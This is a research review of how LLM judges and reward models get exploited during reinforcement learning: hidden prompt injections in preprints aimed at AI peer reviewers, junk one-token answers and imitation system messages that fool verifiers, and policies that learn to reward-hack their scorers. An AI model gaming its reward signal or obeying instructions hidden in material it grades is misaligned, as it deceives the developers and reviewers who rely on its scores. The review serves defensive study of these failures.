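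Some attackers don't experiment on any model. In *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, Lin (2025) found 18 preprints containing instructions to AI reviewers in white or microscopic text. Ten asked for a positive review, three asked for acceptance and two asked for both. The other three dictated the review in some detail, including which trivial weaknesses to mention. One author defended the practice as a trap for reviewers who use AI against the rules, but Lin points out that a trap wouldn't need to ask for praise. The count is a lower bound, because authors could remove the text before posting a paper publicly.

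The evidence on whether these instructions work is mixed. Lin cites an experiment in which injected text raised average review scores from 5.34 to 7.99. In Lin's own test, hidden instructions had no effect when the user explicitly asked for a negative review.

ICML, a large machine-learning conference, forbids authors from planting such instructions, but in 2026 its organizers planted their own. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how they hid an instruction in each submission to include two phrases in the review, picked at random from a list of 170,000. Most leading models obeyed in over 80% of tests. The organizers caught 795 reviews by people who had agreed not to use AI, and rejected 497 papers as a result. The 80% figure probably overstates how often an instruction to give a high score would succeed, because including an odd phrase compromises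 a review much less than praising a bad paper.

Most defences are weak. In one study that Al Masoud and colleagues review, attacks evaded individual defences 32% to 67% of the time, while committees of seven dissimilar judges cut the attacks' success rate to between 10% and 19%. In another, changing the judge's prompt template shifted its robustness by up to 40 percentage points, so a developer who uses the same model with a different prompt could see a very different attack success rate.

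### The missing premise

Training can find an attack if the policy happens to produce the whole attack at once, or if it can reach the attack through intermediate texts that each score higher than the last.

Perplexity gives a rough idea of how likely the policy is to write an attack whole. A perplexity of 100 means that the model gave each token a probability of 1 in 100, on (geometric) average. A string of L tokens with perplexity P therefore has a probability of

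P^(−L)

under the model that measured it. Li, Wu and Liu (2025), in *AdvJudge-Zero*, put the perplexity of strings found by gradient-based attacks at between a million and 100 million, and write that "a real RL policy would never sample" them. The arithmetic bears this out. Seven tokens at a perplexity of a million have a probability of 10^−42, and a training run like those of Lyu and colleagues contains 76,800 answers.

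Li, Wu and Liu instead searched short strings to which the judge model assigns relatively high probability, with perplexities between 1 and 100. At a perplexity of 3, a seven-token string has a probability of 1 in 2,187 and would appear about 35 times in a run of that size. At a perplexity of 100, the probability is 1 in 100 trillion. An attack with low perplexity can therefore still be too rare for training to find. The policy is also a different model with a different prompt, so its probabilities may be higher or lower.

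Whether a policy can reach an exploit gradually depends partly on the form of the reward. Zheng's search measured progress by the probability of the target verdict, so it could keep a change that raised that probability slightly without yet altering the verdict. The expected grade used in direct RLAIF also reflects such small improvements, but a reward of only 1 or 0 does not.

### Evidence on both sides

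Several results suggest that the most effective attacks are very different from ordinary text. Before building their counterfeit prompts, Zheng and colleagues tried constant answers that simply argued for a high rating, and GPT-4 preferred these less than 1% of the time. Optimizing a string without the handwritten structure didn't work on GPT-4 either. A policy starting from normal prose would have to produce many kinds of text that the judge rejects before it reached one of these attacks.

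Lyu and colleagues ran controls without planting any patterns in the policy. Three runs used hard problems and the most vulnerable of their main judges, and none led to an exploit within 300 steps. In a further run, against a judge that policies had exploited in earlier work, only five of the policy's 76,800 answers were of the listed kinds. The judges' weaknesses were real, but the policy produced the patterns too rarely for training to find them in that time.

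An attack's success also depends on how it is presented. Li, Wu and Liu first submitted their strings as complete answers. In 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset, more than 90% of prompts had at least one string that fooled the judge. The attacker had as many tries at each prompt as there were strings, sometimes hundreds, and the median string worked on 30.3% of prompts. When they attached the strings to a wrong solution instead, success fell to 27.5% for a small Llama judge and at most 23% for the Qwen and Gemma judges. A policy that has learned to write full solutions is closer to this second case.

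Training does sometimes find an attack unaided. Li, Wu and Liu trained policies with GRPO against a 30-billion-parameter Qwen judge, without showing the policies any attack strings. Five of ten runs on competition mathematics problems collapsed into answers that the judge wrongly accepted, as did three of ten on school mathematics. This judge could be fooled by text very close to ordinary writing. On four datasets, it accepted a common one-word acknowledgement, submitted in place of a wrong answer, between 50% and 87% of the time.

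The preamble experiment is also evidence that optimization can find exploits, because Alazraki and colleagues used reinforcement learning with the judge's grade as the only reward. The training exploited a bias toward neat layout, which GPT-4o also showed in Su's accidental case. But the exploit was mild, raising scores by less than a point and leaving quality about the same. A policy whose own weights change might exploit a judge more than a fixed model following instructions.

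Ordinary persuasion can also raise scores. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) added persuasive language to wrong solutions on six mathematics benchmarks and found that judges' scores rose by up to 8% on average. Larger judges did little better, and warning the judge didn't remove the effect. These results are compatible with GPT-4's rejection of Zheng's persuasive answers, because those answers contained no solution. Persuasion seems to help wrong answers that look like solutions, which a policy often produces during training.

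Most of the attacks that training has found consist of things policies already write, such as headings, stock openers and confident remarks. When an attack of this kind has a high success rate, there is a serious risk that training will exploit it. A gradient-optimized string with a high success rate is mainly a concern because people could use it deliberately. As policies improve, training could find other kinds of attack too. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), for instance, a trained policy learned to do well on Arena-Hard by writing text aimed at the judge.

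Resistance to known attacks doesn't guarantee safe training either. General-Verifier, a model trained to check answers, accepted the transferred strings on less than 4% of prompts in every dataset, but Li, Wu and Liu observed reward hacking when they used it as the reward. A different attack, which imitated General-Verifier's prompt format, fooled it 32% of the time on competition mathematics. Mahmoud's policies gained undeserved credit for criteria they had only partly met, without producing anything an attacker would recognize as an attack.

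### Does hardening a scorer help training?

If attacks and training exploit some of the same weaknesses, making a scorer resist attacks should also make it a better reward. Li, Wu and Liu fine-tuned their 30-billion-parameter judge to reject the strings they had discovered. Its acceptance rate for them, again counting any success among many strings, fell from 99.4% to 3.7%. None of the 20 training runs with the fine-tuned judge collapsed, compared with eight of 20 before. But they had looked for strings a policy might write, and the fine-tuned judge is no longer off-the-shelf.

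Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, tested a wider set of attacks on learned reward models, along with two kinds of search model. The attacks included typing errors, word swaps chosen with gradients, plausible word substitutions and unrelated sentences inserted into an answer. None of these edits should raise an answer's score. For typing errors, gradient-chosen swaps and inserted sentences, the researchers added a penalty to the usual training objective whenever one did:

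max(0, score of edited text − score of original)²

They combined this with training on small disturbances to the model's internal representation of each word. The combined method cut the success rate of typing-error attacks on a 3-billion-parameter reward model from 93.3% to 62.7%, and that of gradient-chosen swaps from 95.3% to 64.7%. Inserted sentences raised the score 0.03% of the time, down from 2.33%. Plausible word substitutions still succeeded 97% of the time, though they needed more edits.

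Tamber and colleagues then trained 8-billion-parameter policies against ordinary and hardened reward models of the same size. The policies trained against hardened models stayed closer to the starting model, measured by KL divergence per token, and a language-model judge preferred their answers more often. With medium-strength hardening and the weaker of two KL penalties, they won 46.3% of comparisons and lost 42.6%. With the stronger penalty, they won 46.1% and lost 39.9%.

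The best sign in the study that robustness itself helped comes from the high-strength hardened reward model. It predicted preferences on held-out data less accurately than the ordinary reward model, yet the policies trained with it were better. The medium-strength version predicted those preferences more accurately than the ordinary model, so accuracy alone could explain any improvement in its policies.

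The experiment is modest evidence about off-the-shelf judges, because every scorer in it was trained, and a prompted judge may have different weaknesses. The margins are small, and they depend on the verdicts of another language model, Gemini 3 Flash, which could share some biases with the reward models. The detailed attack results come from the 3-billion-parameter reward model, while the policy comparisons used the 8-billion-parameter one. Policies trained with the high-strength version also didn't differ significantly from those trained with the medium-strength one, so the study doesn't show that each gain in robustness makes a scorer safer to optimize.

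## Off-the-shelf judges compared with trained reward models

Tamber and colleagues tested only trained scorers, so their results don't show whether training a model to score makes it easier or harder to exploit.

People who expect an off-the-shelf judge to be harder to exploit usually argue first that a reward model becomes less reliable as the policy's outputs move away from the reward model's training data, and that an off-the-shelf judge avoids this problem because it has no reward-model training data. They add that a large general model has more knowledge than a small reward model, so it should detect more kinds of bad answer, and that if the policy does find an exploit, developers can forbid it in the judge's prompt the same day.

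One argument against a prompted judge is that it reads the answer as part of the same text as its instructions, so an answer can contain claims or commands aimed at the judge. Nobody has trained it to reject worthless answers, such as a lone punctuation mark. Its grades are often coarse too, and once most answers get a 9 out of 10, the grades barely distinguish better answers from worse ones.

### Direct scoring and staleness

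Lee and colleagues proposed direct scoring partly to avoid the problem of reward models going stale, and they compared the two methods under unusually even conditions. Both policies learned to summarize Reddit posts, with all feedback coming from the same small model, PaLM 2 XS. In one version, it labelled pairs of summaries, and the researchers trained a reward model of the same size on the labels. In the other, it scored each summary from 1 to 10 during training, without a reward model. People preferred the directly scored policy to the starting model 74% of the time, compared with 68% for the policy trained with the reward model. When people saw summaries from the two trained policies side by side, they chose the directly scored one 60% of the time.

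Direct scoring also worked for helpful dialogue, where people preferred the trained policy 66% of the time even though the judge and the starting policy were the same model. PaLM 2 XS isn't an especially accurate judge. It agreed with people on only 62.7% of summary comparisons, against 78.0% for the largest PaLM 2. A judge can evidently improve a policy without being very accurate, presumably because many of its errors don't favour any particular kind of response.

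Lee and colleagues suggest two reasons for the 60%: training a reward model on the judge's labels loses information, and direct scoring avoids staleness. The experiment can't separate these two effects. It also changed the judge's question from which of two summaries is better to how good one summary is. Most importantly, the human ratings compare finished policies. They are good evidence that direct scoring produced better summaries in 2023, but don't show where quality would have peaked under either reward or how far it would then have fallen.

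### Judges that accept empty answers

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run in which a much stronger off-the-shelf judge failed. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, saw the question, a reference answer and the answer from the 7-billion-parameter policy. During training, the policy's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and its KL divergence rose sharply. On 5,000 new questions, 94% of the trained policy's answers consisted only of the same two-word stock opener. The judge accepted about 90% of the policy's answers.

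The judge was ten times the size of the policy and was given the correct answer, so a lack of knowledge or information doesn't explain the failure. The run was also short, with 30,000 questions and four answers to each, or at most 120,000 answers.

Zhao and colleagues then submitted ten strings, either punctuation marks or stock opening phrases, as answers to questions from five benchmarks. The table gives the share of these answers that each judge accepted, averaged over all strings and benchmarks, and the highest share it accepted for any one string on any one benchmark.

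| Judge | Trained to verify answers? | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | No | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | No | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | No | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | No | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | No | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| o1 | No | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Omni-Judge | Yes | 14.3% | 54.1% |
| General-Verifier | Yes | 9.7% | 87.0% |
| Multi-sub RM | Yes | 1.1% | 11.5% |
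| Master-RM-7B | Yes, including on worthless answers | 0.1% | 2.9% |

The trained verifiers did better on average but still had large failures in some cases. General-Verifier accepted one opener on 87% of problems from the AIME, a mathematics competition, but almost never accepted several of the other strings.

The most useful comparison is between Qwen2.5-7B and the two verifiers built from it. Multi-sub RM is the same model fine-tuned on 160,000 labelled answers, and its average is 1.1% instead of 12.6%. The labels came from Qwen2.5-72B, which itself accepts two thirds of these strings. Multi-sub RM is far more robust than the model that labelled its training data, probably because that model was labelling ordinary attempts at the questions and did that well. Some of the improvement may come from the prompt, since each verifier used its own default prompt and Qwen2.5-7B used a general one.

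To make Master-RM, Zhao and colleagues added 20,000 worthless answers to the same training data. Each was the first sentence of a step-by-step solution written by GPT-4o-mini, and was labelled wrong. The 7-billion-parameter Master-RM accepted almost none of the ten test strings, although none of them was among these sentences and the punctuation marks look nothing like an opening sentence. The training didn't make it too strict either, since its agreement with human judgments (Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) was 0.90, compared with 0.80 for the untrained model.

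This supports the premise that an off-the-shelf judge is vulnerable because it never trained on junk, and it shows that the repair takes little effort. But Zhao and colleagues didn't train a policy against Master-RM, so the best evidence that such a repair keeps working under optimization is still the experiment by Li, Wu and Liu. They fine-tuned their judge on the strings they had found, and none of 20 runs collapsed afterward.

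### Correcting a prompt and correcting a reward model

Changing the judge's prompt can do nearly as much as fine-tuning. When Zhao and colleagues removed the question and left only the reference and the policy's answer, Qwen2.5-72B's acceptance rate fell from 87.6% to zero on school mathematics and from 78.7% to 2.8% on a harder set. The effect varied on general reasoning questions, where the rate fell from 51.4% to 4.9% on one set but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on another. For many general reasoning tasks, the judge also needs the question to decide whether two answers mean the same thing.

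Model size had an odd effect. Among Qwen2.5 models, the 0.5-billion-parameter judge accepted the fewest strings, but its verdicts were close to chance. The models with 7 and 14 billion parameters combined low acceptance with good accuracy, but acceptance rose sharply at 32 and 72 billion. Zhao and colleagues suspect that large models tend to solve the problem themselves and then check the reference against their own solution, ignoring the answer they were supposed to grade. If they are right, the same change would prevent this, because the judge couldn't see the question.

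Other plausible corrections backfired on the smaller model. Asking Qwen2.5-7B to reason first and taking a majority vote over five attempts raised its average acceptance rate from 12.6% to 40.4%, but the same treatment lowered the 72-billion-parameter model's rate from 66.8% to 50.9%. Developers can change a prompt in minutes, but they have to test the new prompt as carefully as a new judge.

Learned reward models are also easier to correct than the usual argument assumes. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) introduced RewardHackBench, a benchmark of 1,203 pairs of answers. In each pair, one answer is good and the other has a similar length and structure but contains one deliberate flaw, such as an invented authority, a missing reasoning step or an omitted caveat. About two thirds of the pairs concern law, policy and compliance. For these, lawyers wrote or revised the good answers, GPT-5-mini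 added the flaws, and law students checked the results.

Eight open scalar reward models, with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters, preferred the better answer in 67.5% to 84.1% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Each had at least one serious weakness. For example, a 3-billion-parameter model was right every time on one kind of faulty reasoning, but when the flaw was a missing caveat, it preferred the better answer only 21% of the time, which means it usually rewarded overconfidence.

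Liu, Bo and colleagues then corrected the models without retraining them. A scalar reward model computes its score as w · h, where h is a list of numbers representing the answer and w is a fixed list of weights. For each weakness, they took the pairs that fooled the model and averaged the difference in h between the flawed and the good answer. This gives a direction, v, along which flawed answers gain undeserved reward. They then edited w by subtracting α times its component along v. Suppose that moving one unit along v originally adds 2 points to the score. With α = 1 it adds nothing, with α = 1.25 it subtracts half a point, and with α = 2.50 it subtracts 3 points. The values they chose ranged from 1.10 to 2.50, so every edited model penalizes the pattern.

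The edit raised the rate of correct preferences on the targeted weaknesses by an average of 21.1 percentage points, 13.7 points more than the better of two fine-tuning methods. It needs a few dozen examples of the weakness. Changing a judge's prompt has, in effect, the same requirement, because in both cases someone has to know about the exploit. This study didn't test whether either correction lasts under further optimization.

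RewardHackBench contains no prompted judges, so it can't show which kind of scorer is easier to fool. We also can't compare its error rates with Zhao's, because a fluent legal answer with one flaw is much harder to reject than an answer that is only a colon.

### Fine-tuning that made a verifier easier to exploit

Training on labelled answers appears to have made Qwen2.5-7B more robust, but a similar procedure had the opposite effect in *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). That study concerns checking mathematics answers against a reference. The usual checker is a program with hand-written rules, which almost never accepts a wrong answer but rejects correct ones written in an unexpected form, such as 45° when the reference is π/4. One widely used program rejected about 6% of correct answers on one mathematics training set, 12% on another and 53% on general science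 questions.

To recover these answers, Huang and colleagues built a hybrid checker in which a language model rechecks every answer that the program rejects. With an off-the-shelf reasoning model of 1.5 billion parameters as the second checker, the share of correct answers accepted on the first training set rose from 93.5% to 96.8%, and 98.6% of accepted answers were still correct. A 7-billion-parameter policy trained with the hybrid averaged 57.3 on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 55.0 with the program alone, and training took about a quarter longer.

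The hybrid design protects correct answers, but the language model still has to judge every worthless one, because the program rejects them all and passes its rejections to the language model.

Huang and colleagues next fine-tuned the 1.5-billion-parameter model on about 20,000 of its own judgments that agreed with GPT-4o's. On the difficult answers that the program had rejected, the model's recall rose from 0.49 to 0.62 and its precision from 0.68 to 0.73. As a reward, however, it failed after about 450 steps, when the training reward jumped while GPT-4o's assessment of the same answers fell steeply. Most of the exploits were a single symbol or a long run of random characters. In one case, the reference answer was 0.3 and the policy's entire answer was an opening brace. In the verifier's written reasoning, the brace was a set containing 0.3 and therefore equivalent to the number.

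Policies exploited the fine-tuned verifier on two other training sets. After training on the science questions, the policy scored 35.9% on a graduate-level test, slightly lower than before.

The researchers also submitted 13 kinds of worthless answer to each verifier on 471 problems. The table compares each verifier's average acceptance rate with the results of using it in a hybrid reward.

| Verifier | Fine-tuned to verify? | Reasons first? | Junk accepted | As a reward |
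|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned reasoning model, 1.5 billion | No | Yes | 12.3% | No hacking seen |
| The same model, fine-tuned | Yes | Yes | 18.8% | Hacked after about 450 steps |
| General-Verifier, 1.5 billion | Yes | Yes | 7.7% | No hacking seen |
| xVerify, 3 billion | Yes | No | 0.4% | No hacking seen |

Two of the three fine-tuned verifiers were harder to fool than the untuned model, so fine-tuning itself isn't the problem. Huang and colleagues attribute the difference in robustness to whether a verifier is generative or, like xVerify, discriminative, meaning it doesn't reason before giving a verdict. They suggest that written reasoning gives a worthless answer more chances to mislead the verifier, as the opening brace did, and that training only on right-or-wrong verdicts may teach a model to ignore surface features.

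As part of a hybrid reward, xVerify remained reliable for all 550 steps of its run. The training reward never exceeded GPT-4o's assessment by more than 0.004, and the difference didn't grow. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 6.9% at step 50 to 21.7%. This run is also evidence against the argument from staleness, because xVerify was a trained scorer that wasn't updated as the policy changed. But comparing a short final answer with a reference is a favourable case, because a policy can change its whole style of reasoning while its final answers look much the same.

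xVerify also differs from the failed verifier in its training data and size. Size is probably not the reason for its robustness, because a version with 0.5 billion parameters accepted only 0.1% of the junk.

Across both studies, the verifiers that were hardest to fool (xVerify, Multi-sub RM and Master-RM) were all trained on labelled answers and all give a verdict without reasoning first. Neither property was enough alone. Qwen2.5-72B gave direct verdicts but had no such training, and it accepted most of Zhao's strings. General-Verifier and Huang's fine-tuned model had the training but reasoned first, and both accepted far more junk than xVerify did.

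### How strong is the evidence against fine-tuning?

Different prompts weaken the comparison between the untuned model and its fine-tuned version. Huang and colleagues told their untuned verifiers to reject nonsense such as random strings, and left the question out of the prompt. They gave the fine-tuned verifiers the question but no such instruction. Both differences probably favour the untuned model.

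The prompt could have a very large effect. With Huang's prompt, Qwen2.5-72B accepted lone symbols 0.4% of the time. With Zhao's standard prompt, which includes the question, the same model accepted single punctuation marks on 77% to 87% of problems in one mathematics benchmark. Larger Qwen2.5 models were generally more robust than smaller ones in Huang's test, whereas Zhao and colleagues found the opposite at the largest sizes. We would expect this difference if large judges go wrong by solving the question themselves.

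The acceptance rates for particular patterns don't fully explain the hacking either. Fine-tuning raised the acceptance of lone symbols only from 23.6% to 29.5% and lowered that of random characters from 20.8% to 10.6%, yet the policy exploited both patterns. Huang and colleagues suggest that the policy wasn't strong enough to exploit the untuned verifier, but both runs started from the same policy. Lyu and colleagues' account of exposure implies that such similar rates should lead to exploits at fairly similar times, so the policy might have exploited the untuned verifier too in a longer run. The two verifiers were also compared in training on only one dataset, with one run each. Lyu's later comparison, in which policies exploited a fine-tuned judge more often than the original, is better evidence that this kind of fine-tuning can backfire.

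Some of Huang's 13 patterns contain commands or imitate system messages, so they also help test the premise that an answer can address its judge. Qwen2.5-72B accepted imitation system messages 10% of the time, and its mathematics-specialized version accepted them 32% of the time. The 1.5-billion-parameter verifier accepted them 1.7% of the time before fine-tuning and 32.5% after. xVerify reads the same text and accepted it less than 1% of the time, so a scorer can read a command without acting on it. In training, the policies learned to write symbols, random characters and stock openers, which don't tell the judge to do anything. The premise therefore matters more for deliberate attacks than for the exploits that policies have found in these experiments.

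### Whether general knowledge helps

Agnihotri and Kapoor compared three scorers on four sets of answers. One was an off-the-shelf judge with 27 billion parameters. Another was a scalar reward model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 26 million preference pairs. The last was their own company's decision model, built on the same backbone as the judge but with further training in general decision making. They gave each scorer the same 100 labelled examples for calibration. The table shows how often each was right:

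| Benchmark | Off-the-shelf judge | Scalar reward model | Decision model |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPE (is this answer correct?) | 65.8% | 66.8% | 73.5% |
| JudgeBench | 70.8% | 74.4% | 78.0% |
| RM-Bench | 84.8% | 95.1% | 89.1% |
| RewardBench 2 | 84.7% | 89.4% | 85.2% |

The off-the-shelf judge came last on all four benchmarks, although it was more than three times the size of the reward model. It nearly matched the reward model on PPE, which tests correctness, and was furthest behind on RM-Bench, whose preference pairs resemble the reward model's training data. A larger model with general knowledge therefore doesn't necessarily judge better than a smaller specialist, at least on answers like those the specialist was trained on.

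The equal-label control ensures that no scorer gains from having more calibration data, but it doesn't account for the 26 million pairs that only the reward model had seen. In a more informative control, Agnihotri and Kapoor used 1,600 labels to train a new output layer on the off-the-shelf judge's internal states. On PPE, this improved the judge's Brier score (the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, where lower is better) from 0.217 to 0.198, compared with 0.177 for a new layer on the decision model. The judge's internal states evidently contain information about correctness that its prompted verdict doesn't use. Since both models were given new output layers, the decision model's remaining lead must come from what its extra training changed inside the model.

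These results all measure accuracy on fixed sets of answers, and Huang's fine-tuned verifier is a reason not to assume that an accurate scorer will resist optimization. Agnihotri and Kapoor did train policies with two of the three scorers, without reference answers. A 1.7-billion-parameter policy solved 72.2% of problems on a mathematics test before training. It solved 75.5% after training with the off-the-shelf judge, 76.8% with the decision model, 76.9% with the answer key and 72.8% with random rewards. The difference between the judge and the decision model is within the noise, with a 95% interval from −0.5 to 3.1 points.

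They saw no hacking of the decision model, and the off-the-shelf judge's average reward stayed below the policy's true accuracy throughout. But each run scored only 25,600 answers. The policy in Huang's experiment had written about 3.7 million by step 450, when it began to exploit the fine-tuned verifier, and Zhao's run collapsed within 120,000. These results are therefore only weak evidence that either scorer would resist hacking in a full-length run.

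The decision model became overconfident on problems that the policy mostly failed. Its calibration came from other models' answers to problems of mixed difficulty and no longer held when 83% of the answers were wrong. This mild form of staleness could affect a prompted judge just as easily if developers calibrate it once and then freeze it.

### Coarse grades

*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) defines two measures of how coarse a judge's rewards are. The tie rate is the share of pairs of answers to the same prompt that get identical rewards, and the uniformity rate is the share of answer groups in which all the rewards are identical. If a judge gives eight answers the grades 9, 9, 9, 9, 9, 8, 8 and 7, then 11 of the 28 pairs tie, so the tie rate is 39%. A uniform group gives GRPO no training signal, so a judge that gives nearly everything a 9 wastes much of the training,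 though this doesn't make it exploitable.

Nearly saturated grades are more worrying than fully saturated ones. Because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, the scale of the differences cancels out. If seven answers score 0.90 and one scores 0.91, the last gets an advantage of 2.65, the same as if it had scored 1 and the others 0. When a judge can barely distinguish answers by quality, a slight preference for headings or a confident tone could decide which answers the optimizer reinforces.

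Taking the expected grade, as direct RLAIF does, breaks ties but leaves more of these tiny differences for the optimizer to act on. Scalar reward models give even finer scores, so the problem isn't specific to judges. Agnihotri and Kapoor avoided the problem by using a version of GRPO that subtracts the group's mean without dividing by the standard deviation, which keeps a difference of 0.01 small. None of these studies tested whether nearly saturated grades lead to more hacking.

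### The comparison still missing

These experiments varied different properties of the scorer, often more than one at a time:

| Comparison | Intended difference | What else differed | Did optimization reach the point of hacking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues: direct judge and distilled reward model | Training to score | Grading one answer or comparing two | Not measured |
| Zhao and colleagues: Qwen2.5-7B and Multi-sub RM | Training to score | Prompt | No policy trained |
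| Huang and colleagues: verifier before and after fine-tuning | Training to score | Prompt | Yes, for the fine-tuned version |
| Huang and colleagues: fine-tuned verifier and xVerify | Reasoning before the verdict | Size and training data | Yes, for the fine-tuned verifier |
| Agnihotri and Kapoor: prompted judge and decision model | Training in general decision making | Output layer | No |
| RewardHackBench: eight scalar reward models | None of the four distinctions | Size, base model and training data | No policy trained |

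None of them varied whether the scorer sees a reference answer or changes during the run. The clearest cases of hacking all come from scorers that see a reference, while the comparisons without one stopped before any hacking appeared. This is unfortunate, because developers most want judges for tasks that have no reference.

None of these studies compares a prompted judge with a scalar reward model built from the same base model on an open-ended task, with optimization continuing until true quality falls under at least one of them. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) includes both trained reward models and prompted judges, but uses them to test a training method that reduces hacking. Raychev and colleagues continued optimizing until quality fell, but both of their judges were generative, and the trained one had learned from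 the gold model's labels. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* also trains its fine-tuned judges on labels from its gold standard, gpt-oss-120b.

A fair test would need human labels, or a gold standard unrelated to either scorer. It would also need equal effort on both sides, since comparing a carefully tested prompt with a hastily trained reward model, or the reverse, would mostly measure the difference in effort. Each would need several runs, because whether a policy finds an exploit depends partly on chance. Lee and colleagues' 2023 summarization experiment had most of the right design. Extending it would mean training both policies for much longer and having people rate summaries from checkpoints along the way.

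## Whether a stronger judge, or one that reasons first, resists longer

A developer who trains against an off-the-shelf judge can often pay for a larger one or let it reason before scoring. Both changes usually make a judge more accurate on fixed test sets, but that improvement doesn't show that they stop a policy from exploiting the judge.

How badly a policy exploits a judge may depend on the judge's ability alone, or on the gap between the judge's ability and the policy's. In either case, a stronger judge should help with the current policy. If only the judge's ability matters, a judge that works with one policy should work about as well with a more capable one. If the gap matters, the same judge becomes easier to exploit as the policy improves.

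### Twelve pairs of policy and judge

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, paired policies and judges of various strengths, so that some pairs had similar gaps in strength but different judges. The policies solved school mathematics word problems from GSM8K. They were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, which solved 33% and 61% of 200 held-out problems after fine-tuning on worked solutions. The eight judges were off-the-shelf models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters.

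Each judge received the problem and the policy's solution but no reference answer. It was prompted to say whether the final answer was correct, and the reward depended on how much more probable "Yes" was than "No". Training used GRPO for 150 to 250 steps, with 64 answers per step and no KL penalty.

Wang measured each judge's discrimination by its AUC, the probability that it scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5, and the judges started between 0.68 and 0.89. For each pair, Wang then set a threshold at which the judge accepted 80% of the initial policy's correct answers, and tracked the false-positive rate (FPR) at that threshold. The depth of hacking is how much of the possible rise in false positives took place:

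depth = (FPR late in training − FPR at the start) / (1 − FPR at the start)

"Late" means steps 101 to 150. With the best judge and the smaller policy, the rate rose from 0.16 to 0.47, so the depth was 0.31/0.84, or 0.37. The onset is the step at which this fraction first reached 0.3 and stayed there for two measurements in a row.

The table shows the seven judges that scored the smaller policy, which started with an accuracy of 33%:

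| Judge | AUC at start | FPR, start | FPR, late | Depth | Onset (step) | Accuracy at step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.89 | 0.16 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 49 | 33% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.84 | 0.27 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 17 | 25% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.84 | 0.28 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 23 | 30% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.83 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 17 | 21% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.76 | 0.45 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 19 | 11% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.76 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 13 | 2% |
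| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.74 | 0.45 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 14 | 9% |

The judge's acceptance rate rose in all 11 pairs where Wang recorded it, but average held-out accuracy did not rise by more than four percentage points in any of the 12 pairs. With the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge and the smaller policy, acceptance of held-out answers rose from 57% to 91% while accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. By the end, even the best judge accepted 47% of the smaller policy's wrong answers and 54% of the larger policy's.

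Accuracy on the training problems would have made the results look better, because it rose in 11 of the 12 pairs. Wang checked four of those 11 and found that the policy's sampling had mostly become less random. The policy gave its most probable answer more consistently, but that answer was hardly more likely to be right than before.

To test how much of this was due to the judge, Wang repeated the training with the answer key as the reward. The larger policy's held-out accuracy rose by 5.4 points (95% interval 1.3 to 9.6), so its earlier lack of improvement was due to the judge. The smaller policy gained 2.2 points, with an interval that includes zero. It may not have been able to learn much from any reward in so short a run.

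### Fluent wrong answers

The exploits in these runs were incorrect solutions rather than punctuation marks or stock openers. In one problem, Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. The larger policy correctly worked out 5, 8 and 28, then gave the total as 31 instead of 41. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge accepted this answer with a score of 0.82 out of 1.

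A language-model agent classified 220 answers that the judge had accepted but the answer key had marked wrong. The first error was a wrong approach in 127, an arithmetic slip in 54 and a misread quantity in 28. In 11 of the 12 pairs, the wrong answers the judge accepted were shorter than the ones it rejected, so the policies weren't getting wrong answers accepted by padding them.

The initial policies already wrote answers like these, which helps explain why hacking began so early. In the first steps with the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, about 76% of the smaller policy's sampled answers were wrong, and the judge would accept 27% of those. With 64 answers per step, that is about 13 wrong answers accepted, compared with about 12 correct ones. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, correctness fell from the start when the proportions of accepted wrong and correct answers were similar to these.

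The kind of exploit may also explain why accuracy on ordinary answers was informative here but not in Lyu's and Huang's experiments. Wang's policies fooled the judge with ordinary wrong answers, the kind the AUC covers, rather than with symbols and gibberish.

### What twelve pairs can't settle

Wang defines the capability gap as

log(AUC / (1 − AUC)) − log(accuracy / (1 − accuracy))

where accuracy is the initial policy's. For the smaller policy and the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, this is 1.69 + 0.71 = 2.40. For the larger policy and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge, it is 1.49. If the gap set the pace, the first judge should have held out at least as long as the second. Instead, the policy began exploiting it at about step 17, compared with step 45, and the depth was 0.82 compared with 0.41. A second comparison, which Wang had also chosen in advance, came out the same way.

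Across all 12 pairs, the rank correlation between depth and the judge's AUC was −0.69, with a 95% interval from −0.94 to −0.14. The correlation between depth and the gap was −0.30, with an interval that includes zero. This favours the judge's own ability over the gap as the explanation, but the two correlations aren't reliably different. Within a policy, the gap is the AUC on another scale minus a constant, so only the contrast between the two policies can separate the explanations. For onset, neither correlation was clearly different from zero. The pairs also share judges and policies, so these intervals understate the real uncertainty.

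The design also says little about a policy that is more capable than its judge, which is the situation the gap claim warns about. Only one judge was smaller than its policy, and it solved the problems about as well. (Google DeepMind researchers did train against a judge weaker than the policy, and found that weakening it further sped up the hacking.)

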